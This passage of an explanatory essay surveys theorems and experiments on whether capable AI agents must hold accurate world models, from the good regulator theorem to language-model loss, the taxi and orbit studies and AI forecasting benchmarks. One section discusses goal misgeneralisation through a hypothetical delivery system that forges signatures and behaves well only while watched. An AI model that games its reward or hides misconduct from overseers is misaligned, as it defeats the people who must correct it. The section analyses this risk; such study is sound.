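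Their proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose a controller sets the fans in a road tunnel according to the amount of smoke. The proof measures success by how predictable the outcome is, which here means the air quality. If the best possible controller sometimes uses one setting for heavy smoke and sometimes another, both settings must produce the same air quality, because otherwise it would vary more than it has to. Switching between them is then needless complexity. So the simplest of the best controllers always uses the same setting for the same amount of smoke, and the theorem's phrase "being a model of the tunnel" means only this.

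*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay, calls this notion of a model "rather silly". A controller that runs the fans at full power all day qualifies as a model if full power clears the tunnel no matter how much smoke there is, even though nothing in the controller depends on the smoke. A controller that kept the air equally foul every day would also count as successful, because its outcome is perfectly predictable.

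Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that Conant and Ashby's theorem leaves out good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. They prove a version that covers all good regulators, for deterministic systems that change in steps. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates in response to its sensors.

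For example, a thermostat might turn a heater on at 20°C and off at 24°C, and the temperature might overshoot by up to a degree. An observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 24°C, and "heater off" as the belief that it is between 20°C and 25°C. If the belief is true at the start, it will stay true.

These beliefs can be trivial. The fan controller that always runs at full power has only one internal state, which an observer can interpret as the belief that the fans can clear the current level of smoke. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial beliefs to account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, and that another observer could attribute different ones to the same system. This gives a tester little basis for measuring correspondence,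 because the trivial controller's belief is as true as the thermostat's.

### Reading causes off decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Robust agents learn causal world models* by also requiring the agent to keep making good decisions after its environment changes.

The shop with the cellar shows how their method works. Moving the stock still costs £25 and a flood still ruins £100 of it, but suppose that rain now floods the cellar only some of the time. A tester who can't see the cellar wants to know how often. In a simulation, she sets the chance of rain, tells the shop what it is, and watches whether the shop moves its stock. Leaving the stock in the cellar costs, on average,

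£100 × chance of rain × chance that rain causes a flood

A shop that makes the best decisions will start moving its stock when the expected cost of flooding passes £25. If it starts when the chance of rain reaches 50%, rain must flood the cellar half the time, because £100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = £25. The tester can therefore work out how often rain floods the cellar from the shop's decisions alone.

Real agents aren't perfect, so Richens and Everitt allow for some regret, the gap between what the agent gets and what the best decision would have got. If the shop's decisions may be up to £2.50 a day worse than the best ones, the shop could switch decisions at any chance of rain between 45% and 55%. The tester could then conclude only that rain floods the cellar between 45% and 56% of the time.

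Repeating this trick with other changes reveals which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The tester knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its regret is small after every change of a certain kind. These changes include fixing a variable, altering it by a rule, hiding an observation, and random mixtures of such changes.
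- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its results, as the shop doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.

If the agent has zero regret, the tester can recover the causal structure exactly in almost all such environments. One exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of the agent's results but not their average, because the best decision is then the same whatever the variable's value. If the regret is small but not zero, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and the tester may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

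The recovered model covers only the causes of what the agent is trying to achieve. If the price of fish has no effect on a shop's losses, the agent running the shop can make perfect decisions indefinitely while being completely wrong about that price.

Few agents are known to be as robust as the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who has to make good decisions there without experimenting. This doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who stays on one ward might make good decisions while knowing much less.

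### Reading a model off choices between goals

A tester can also change the goal instead of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a machine and then repairing it, or a choice between several such sequences.

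Suppose the tester wants to know how likely a van is to get through the tunnel without a jam. She gives the agent the goal of making ten trips through it, with either at most r trips free of jams or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives. If it is good at achieving goals, it will commit to the more likely one.

The tester then repeats the question with different values of r. When r is 0, "more than r" is the better choice, and when r is 10, "at most r" is certain. A perfect agent switches somewhere in between. If each trip has a 70% chance of being clear, there is a 65% chance of more than six clear trips but only a 38% chance of more than seven, so the agent switches when r reaches 7. The tester can infer from the switch that the chance of a clear trip is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 trips instead of ten, she could estimate that chance to within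 about one percentage point.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, so Richens and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the tester's estimate can be:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability and n is the number of sub-goals in the longest goal the agent can handle. Each trip takes two sub-goals, one for entering the tunnel and one for what happens next. The failure rate δ is a relative form of regret, so if δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance. The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, when p is 70%.

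| Sub-goals in the longest goal | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15 | 46 |
| 201 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2,001 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The values in the right-hand column get surprisingly small, given that an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as it could. Such an agent can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative's chance of success is at least a tenth of the better one's. If the chances are 95% and 5%, it has to choose correctly. As the number of trips grows, more values of r produce lopsided choices like this, and these values close in on the true probability from both sides.

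For a rare event, however, the tester's estimate could be off by more than the probability itself. If the event has a probability of 0.1% and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals made up of 201 sub-goals, the error could be 0.33 percentage points, over three times the probability. A van could do very well at nearly all its goals without a good estimate of how often the tunnel catches fire.

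A short-sighted agent, which only has to achieve goals at the very next step, needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not *how* likely. If it knows the tunnel is more likely to work than the bridge, it can choose perfectly whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that is good only at such goals.

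The method was also tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

When Richens and colleagues say in their title that agents "contain" world models, they mean that anyone with full access to an agent's choices could calculate the probabilities from them. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would qualify, even if no entry in it was a probability. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or shown anything deeper about what it knows.

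The theorem also holds in only one direction. An agent that is good at long goals must contain an accurate model, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model may still plan badly. Success at long goals is therefore evidence of accurate beliefs, but using accuracy to rank systems by capability requires inferring success from accurate beliefs.

### Extensions to random and partly blind agents

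Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, if their failure rate is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough. For agents that don't randomise, the errors then shrink almost in inverse proportion to the length of the goals, instead of to its square root.

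The same theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. The agent must still know the city, because the goals refer to the real states. A blind van that wanders at random will reach the tunnel eventually, and nothing penalises it for taking a year. The only decision that matters is the first one, between "at most r clear trips" and "more than r", and the agent needs the true probability to get it right. Cifuentes points out that the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the hidden states at all. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

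Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that the agent do reasonably well at every goal with a requirement that it do so on average. This is more realistic, but part of the possible error no longer shrinks as the goals get longer. With an average regret of 5%, the theorem allows an average error of about five percentage points however long the goals are. That guarantee can be weak. In an environment with 20 states, the average probability of moving to any particular one is 5%, so a "model" that put every probability at zero would have the same average error. The guarantee is informative only when the average regret is much smaller.

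Nayebi also works out what an agent must know to succeed. An agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember enough to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. It needs to know what would happen if it took the tunnel or the bridge. But it doesn't need to know whether a van that got stuck in the tunnel yesterday would have got through on the bridge, because no future goal depends on the answer.

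More generally, Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. The earlier result by Richens and colleagues seems to cover the whole environment only because it assumes the agent succeeds at goals about every part of it, so the guarantee covers less for an agent with fewer goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) doesn't require a world model to capture every aspect of the environment, and it notes that researchers use "world model" to mean several different things.

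### Useful perception and true perception

Some researchers think evolution favours inaccurate perception. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, treat biological intelligence as accurate prediction, but they also quote the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that perception grew out of the need to control the body and wasn't designed to supply a detailed inner model. Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues go further in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), arguing that natural selection will usually drive true perception to extinction.

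Suppose an animal has to choose between two pools, each equally likely to hold one, two, three or four buckets of water. Two or three buckets are worth 10 points to it. One is too little to drink and four will drown it, so these are worth nothing. The animal can see only two colours. If one colour means "one or two buckets" and the other means "three or four", the colours track the amount of water, but each covers a good amount and a bad one, so the animal averages 5 points, the same as by choosing blindly. If one colour means "two or three" and the other means "one or four", the animal can't tell the smallest amount from the largest, but it gets 10 points whenever at least one of the pools is good, for an average of 7.5.

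Prakash and colleagues compare two strategies. One estimates the most probable state of the world and acts on the payoff of that state, while the other acts directly on the expected payoff. They prove that the second never does worse, and that for payoffs picked at random it nearly always does better when there are many possible perceptions.

The losing strategy represents accurate belief poorly, though, because it keeps only the best guess and discards the other probabilities. An animal with accurate credences in all the possible states could calculate the expected payoff and do as well as the winner. So the theorem is a good argument against acting on a best guess, but not against having accurate credences.

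Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues gave a different reply in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Animals have many goals, which change from hour to hour, but their eyes can't change to suit each one. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, accurate perception gained the advantage as the number of goals increased.

Suppose the animal in the pool example also bathes, for which it needs at least three buckets of water. The colours that helped it drink are useless for bathing, since each covers one amount that is enough and one that isn't. To drink and bathe well with the same eyes, the animal has to separate {two, three} from {one, four} and also {one, two} from {three, four}. Together, these distinctions identify all four amounts.

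This agrees with the theorems about agents. An animal with one immediate goal is like the short-sighted agent, which can succeed without a model, and in both cases a wider range of goals requires more distinctions. A false model that is value equivalent to the true one for a few plans also stops being adequate as the plans multiply. But the only distinctions required are still those that make a difference to some goal. If two kinds of water are equally good for everything the animal will ever do, selection won't give it eyes that can tell them apart. The colours it sees also don't need to run in order from shallow to deep for it to drink and bathe, as long as each of the four goes with one amount of water.

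### Whether the world corrects beliefs but not goals

If the world pushes capable systems towards accurate beliefs, it might be important that it doesn't push them towards good goals in the same way. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. It has roughly these steps:

1. Questions about what the environment is like have more or less one right answer, and a system that gets them wrong will make false predictions and do worse.
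2. What a system learns by correcting such mistakes on some tasks also helps it with many others.
3. Many different goals fit the same behaviour in training, and having the wrong one doesn't lead to false predictions.
4. Therefore, when a system moves far beyond its training, its capability will carry over more reliably than the goals its developers intended.

Suppose developers train a delivery system by rewarding it for each signature it collects. If it believes that a closed bridge is open, its vans arrive late, it collects fewer signatures, and training corrects the belief. But the system might want to get parcels to customers or only to collect signatures. Both goals lead to the same deliveries during training, so training doesn't correct the goal of only collecting signatures. Later the system discovers that it can forge signatures. Its knowledge of bridges, customers and handwriting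 is as useful for forging as for delivering.

The claim that the world corrects false beliefs is too strong. The theorems give no reason to expect it to correct beliefs about rare events, or about anything that the system's goals don't depend on. If the training signal comes from people, it may also reward the system for agreeing with their mistakes. A defender can reply that the argument requires accuracy only in beliefs that affect what the system can do, and that the theorems support Yudkowsky's argument for these. This step also doesn't require a single measure of correspondence, only that particular mistakes, such as the one about the bridge, have particular harmful consequences.

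The claim about goals has some experimental support. Levine cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations, and says that agents often don't adopt the reward they were trained on as their own goal. Developers and customers are part of the world too, and they do correct bad goals, but only when they notice them. A firm that catches its system forging signatures will retrain it. But a system with accurate enough beliefs about its overseers could avoid forging signatures while they were watching, whatever it wanted.

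Although many goals fit the training, training may not be equally likely to produce each of them. Many false theories also fit any set of observations, yet learning systems often find a theory that works on new cases. The intended goal may likewise carry over to new situations if it is simple to learn or if the developers train on enough varied situations. Experiments can investigate whether it does without a total score for the system's beliefs.

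The conclusion compares how far a system's capability and its intended goals carry over to unfamiliar situations. Researchers could test this by putting one in such situations and sorting its failures into incompetent ones and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues found scattered errors, which is some evidence that accidents will be more common than Yudkowsky expects, though the evidence comes only from much weaker systems.

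The claim that corrections on some tasks help with many others comes closest to needing a single measure. Richens and Everitt's converse supports part of this claim, because a good causal model of an environment is enough for any goal that depends on the same variables. A system that learned about the city to deliver parcels could use the same model to plan a robbery. But this covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues think that an agent can't be reliable at long tasks in a domain where it can't feasibly learn an accurate model, and will have to learn on the spot, no faster than it can interact with the world.

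For capability to carry over to unfamiliar domains as well, accuracy in different domains has to improve together. One number could then summarise most of what a tester wants to know, and a rise in it would be a warning about untested tasks. Otherwise, testers would need a separate score for each domain, as they would with Gamez's measure.

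## Prediction loss and capability in language models

Language models are a natural test of the correspondence claim because developers first train them to lower a single number, their log loss on text. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and its loss is the average error of these predictions over a huge collection of documents. If models with a lower loss reliably do better at other tasks, at least one measure of accuracy ranks them by capability.

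The loss measures how well the model's probabilities match what people write, including their mistakes and fiction, so it measures correspondence to the world only indirectly. After "my dear", a model that predicts detective stories well gives a high probability to "Watson", the name of a fictional character. But people also write a lot about real things, so a model that has learned how tides work will predict a harbour timetable better than one that hasn't.

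Learning a fact lowers a model's prediction loss only as much as it helps the model predict text. Suppose 100 million characters of text about a city mention a closed bridge 100 times. A model that has learned about the closure reduces its total loss by 5 bits per mention, or 500 bits. A second model hasn't learned about it but is slightly better at placing commas, which reduces its loss by a thousandth of a bit per character, or 100,000 bits. The second model has the lower loss, although the first has more accurate information about the city.

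### Evidence that capability follows loss

The best evidence for prediction loss as a measure of capability comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, they compared 31 publicly available models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They calculated how many bits per character each model would need to store recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. This is log loss in another unit, because the better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. They counted per character because developers split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well.

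They then averaged the models' scores on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, coding and maths. The correlation between the average score and the number of bits was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line as the number of bits fell. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

The models' average scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line. This is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it matters for ranking similar models. If the deviations are independent and follow a bell curve, a model with a predicted lead of ten points over another will actually be ahead about 99% of the time, compared with only about two thirds of the time for a predicted lead of two points.

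The result also depends on the choice of text. When Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with loss on general web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. A tester therefore has to choose the tasks before the text. Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the maths correlation, because they seemed to have been trained on some of the benchmark questions and scored higher than their loss predicted.

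In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoided many of the differences between companies' models by training more than 30 of their own. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same basic design for every model, but varied the amount of training text and the model's size, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, six in each language.

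Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. For the three largest training runs, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.99 on trivia questions to −0.83 on maths word problems in Chinese.

On four of the 12 sets, however, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. These four sets were school and professional exams and maths word problems, each in both languages. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

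Other researchers had suggested that sudden improvements like these come from all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues therefore marked the exams again using the Brier score. Giving each option on a four-option question a 25% probability scores 0.75 (lower is better), and the models didn't beat that until they passed the threshold.

The thresholds limit what a tester can learn from the loss. A model whose loss falls from 2.6 to 2.3 will get better at trivia but not at maths problems. A tester couldn't tell from its loss and past scores that its maths is about to improve. Du and colleagues conclude that researchers can't predict every ability of a better model by extrapolating from worse ones.

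### Models with equal loss and different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found models with almost the same loss that performed differently on other tasks. They generated text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum, and tested how well the models could learn to classify sentences.

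Models kept improving at the classification tasks after their loss stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Liu and colleagues also trained some models with an extra objective designed to worsen their performance on other tasks, and these did worse than normally trained models even though their loss was no higher.

One comparison used a hypothetical model that looks up the exactly correct probability of every missing word, so no model can have a lower loss. Yet a simple classifier did better using a trained model's internal representation of a sentence than using these perfect probabilities. The loss measures only the probabilities a model produces, not the internal representation that the classifier relies on.

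Du and colleagues reply that this happens only when models are close to the minimum loss, and that real language models are still far from it. They also tested their models by asking them questions directly, whereas Liu and colleagues trained theirs further for each task. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the loss becomes less useful as a model gets closer to matching text perfectly.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's results from those of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

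Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. The earlier study had trained models on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models scored better for a given loss on web text, but the C4 models scored better for a given loss on computer code. Neither kind of text is obviously the right choice for questions about conversations.

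These results conflict less with the 2024 studies than they first appear to. Huang and colleagues averaged over several benchmarks, which smooths out irregularities in individual ones, and included only models that already had the abilities in question. Du and colleagues kept the training text the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability as long as the training data stay fixed, even if the models differ in size, design and number of training tokens.

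A developer can use the loss to compare versions of a model trained on the same data. Comparing models from different companies is less reliable because the companies use different data. The loss still ranked the models in Huang and colleagues' study fairly well, perhaps because most of them had learned from similar web text.

### What further training changes

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have been trained to predict text and nothing else. Developers usually then train a base model to answer questions and carry out tasks, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. This procedure does not require the model's probabilities to match what people write.

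Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a bridge is closed, but three quarters of the web pages that mention it are out of date and say it is open. A model that predicts those pages as well as possible gives "open" a probability of 75% and has an average loss of 0.81 bits per mention. Now suppose the model is rewarded for true answers until it gives "closed" a probability of 99%. Its loss on the same pages rises to 4.99 bits, about six times as high, although its answer about the bridge is now almost always right.

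Huang and colleagues left out models with further training because these predict questions and answers in a fixed format and are no longer general predictors of text. They also cite a common belief from 2023 that a model gets its intelligence in the first stage of training and changes little afterwards. If that were true, the loss of the base model would still be a good guide to the finished system. They mention some evidence for such a link in maths, but only for the Llama models.

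The belief that prediction loss tracks capability has become harder to defend as developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before they answer. Two systems built on the same base model have the same base loss, but one may be much better at maths. Du and colleagues noted in 2024 that training a model to follow instructions can improve its results on new tasks, including the exams and maths problems for which they had found loss thresholds. The 2024 studies are therefore little help in ranking the finished systems of 2026.

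### The taxi study

Researchers can't tell from a low loss how a model makes its predictions. The model may have an accurate world model, or it may rely on heuristics that happen to work in most test cases. Researchers can best distinguish the two on a subject where they know all the relevant facts.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in a route through Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated the routes partly from records of taxi rides. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks.

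A street almost always led in the direction that the models rated most likely. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Both models had learned the map by the usual standards.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why predicting legal moves is a weak test. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

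A harder test compares two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. Any directions that are possible after one route are possible after the other, so a model with a true map should accept the same continuations after both and score 1. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

To picture what the random-walk model had learned, the researchers asked it for routes between 6,400 pairs of places and had a program draw the map the routes implied. The program started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. It allowed only one street in each direction from each intersection, and limited how many streets could meet at an intersection and how long a street could be. When a route went in a direction where no street existed, the program had to invent one.

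The finished map was impossible, with some streets labelled "north-west" running east and others needing flyovers to cross the streets below. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a different legal direction picked at random. The taxi could still always reach its destination. The table gives the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

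| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides that long would include a detour, and about a third of the rides failed. A single detour apparently made the model fail most of the time. The two models had looked equally good without detours.

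Vafa and colleagues found something similar in language models that solved puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of whether those answers matched.

### Looking for the map inside the model

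A model that loses track of its position can produce routes with impossible turns even if its internal map is accurate, like a driver who has a perfect map but doesn't know where he is on it. An impossible map reconstructed from those routes therefore doesn't prove that the model's internal map is impossible. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the model trained on random walks lost track of its position in this way.

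Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for it. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. They could also work out from the internal activity which intersection a move would lead to, and were right for 89% of legal moves at intersections they had left out when fitting the method.

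They then tested whether the model uses this map. They put the taxi one move from its destination and replaced the pattern for its real position with the pattern for another intersection, from which the last move would be in a different direction. The model chose the move that would have been right from the false position in 93% of 200 trials, but only 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern for a randomly chosen intersection instead.

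The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because the model stores them in a small part of its internal activity. On an ordinary ride, the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out. The rides used to produce the impossible map were much longer than those in training, with a typical distance from start to destination of 32 moves instead of 9. Late in such a ride, the signal could become weaker than the pattern for a wrong intersection, and the model then chose a move that was legal at that intersection but not at the true one.

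Strengthening the signal for the true position reduced mistakes. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on rides with many deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63% to 72%. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test with matching continuations. In every pair, the model had the right position at the end of both routes and went wrong only afterwards. The model therefore scored poorly on the test even though it had correctly recognised that both routes ended at the same position.

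This is good evidence that the random-walk model has a mostly accurate map. But for the model trained on shortest routes, the same method identified only 13% of the intersections reliably and 24% of the connections between them, so Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about that model. The two models differ because shortest routes include far fewer combinations of streets than random walks do.

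Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller model on random walks. Its internal map identified intersections about as well as the larger model's but was somewhat worse at connecting them (82% compared with 89%). Yet the smaller model succeeded on 78% of the rides with detours, compared with 63% for the larger one, because it lost track of its position less often. Ranking the two models by how well they connect the streets would put the larger one first, even though it handled detours worse.

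### The orbit study

A map is useful for many kinds of trip, so learning one could have helped the taxi models. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts the paths of planets would also learn the law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems it wasn't trained on.

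Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets' paths very well, using ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. Newton's law says that

force ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Someone who has grasped the law needs only a few examples to work out the force in a new case. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave their model a few examples and watched how it generalised.

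The researchers trained the model further on the true force at 1% of the points along each orbit of the planets in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the bodies. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

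Vafa and colleagues largely accounted for the fact that a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, which could otherwise have made the test unfair. In the simulated systems, they gave the model the true force at two points in every system on which they tested it, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that only the direction and the relative strength along each orbit mattered. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses, and it produced another wrong formula.

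A better objection is that the test measures how a model learns a new task, which may differ from how it does the old one. The random-walk taxi model had an accurate map that tests of its behaviour had missed, and the orbit model might likewise contain something that corresponds to gravity. Beckmann and colleagues didn't examine the orbit model, so their results don't show whether it does. The orbit model could also have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, which would accurately describe the paths but not the forces.

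Either way, the model's excellent predictions of position didn't help it predict forces. This matters for capability because people want to use such models for tasks beyond the ones they were trained on. Vafa and colleagues also measured this kind of transfer with five types of network trained on the board game Othello. The networks' preferred moves were legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time. After further training on a new question, whether black or white had more pieces, their accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%. The network with the most illegal moves also did worst on the new question, so the first score was somewhat informative, but a range of less than one percentage point in legal moves was little indication of an 18-point range in accuracy on the new question.

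There is much less evidence on large commercial models. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet at 450 points, with the force at 10 of them. They asked the models to predict the values at the remaining points without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models were trained on text containing plenty of physics. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

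High average accuracy is good evidence of a true model only if the test includes enough cases that a false model would get wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model was most likely to lose its position when it had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the long rides behind the impossible map. A model that chose an illegal move in every such position, but made no other mistakes, would still be right 99.9% of the time on ordinary rides, a figure of very little use to a dispatcher whose vans mostly make long trips.

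## Tests of AI beliefs against single-number ratings of capability

Forecasting is a more direct test of a language model's beliefs about the world than predicting existing text, because nobody has written the answers down yet. Researchers can ask AI systems and people about future events, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. They can then check whether the most accurate systems also score highest on other tests.

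### Forecasting real events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the main tests. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced it as a set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when forecasts are submitted. A program generates the questions and regularly updates the set. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest come from databases of data such as share prices. On the test's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, an uninformed guesser 50%, and someone who is always certain and always wrong 0%. The formula 1 − √(Brier score) fits all three points.

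The people in the comparison are superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. Without the adjustment, a system that happened to get predictable questions would look accurate, like the desert forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain every day.

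In 2024, experts beat the best language model at forecasting. They still led a year later, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). A later update put their lead at 0.017, about as much as the models were improving each year, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

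AI systems seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions would also fail to find a real difference.

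Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a fixed past score. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that so many systems enter that one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 slightly worse systems each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the preliminary results on questions from databases, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. However, these aren't 17 independent successes, since three of the submissions came from one company.

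The superforecasters also complained that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI systems benefit from quick access to data rather than good judgement. This is a fair complaint about a contest of judgement, but it doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. How a system reaches its accuracy matters for capability, because one that is good at looking things up may do much worse when there is little to look up.

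### What the Metaculus results involved

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants predicted things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Entrants earned the most points if their predictions were closest to the true answer for longest, so the score rewarded being right early.

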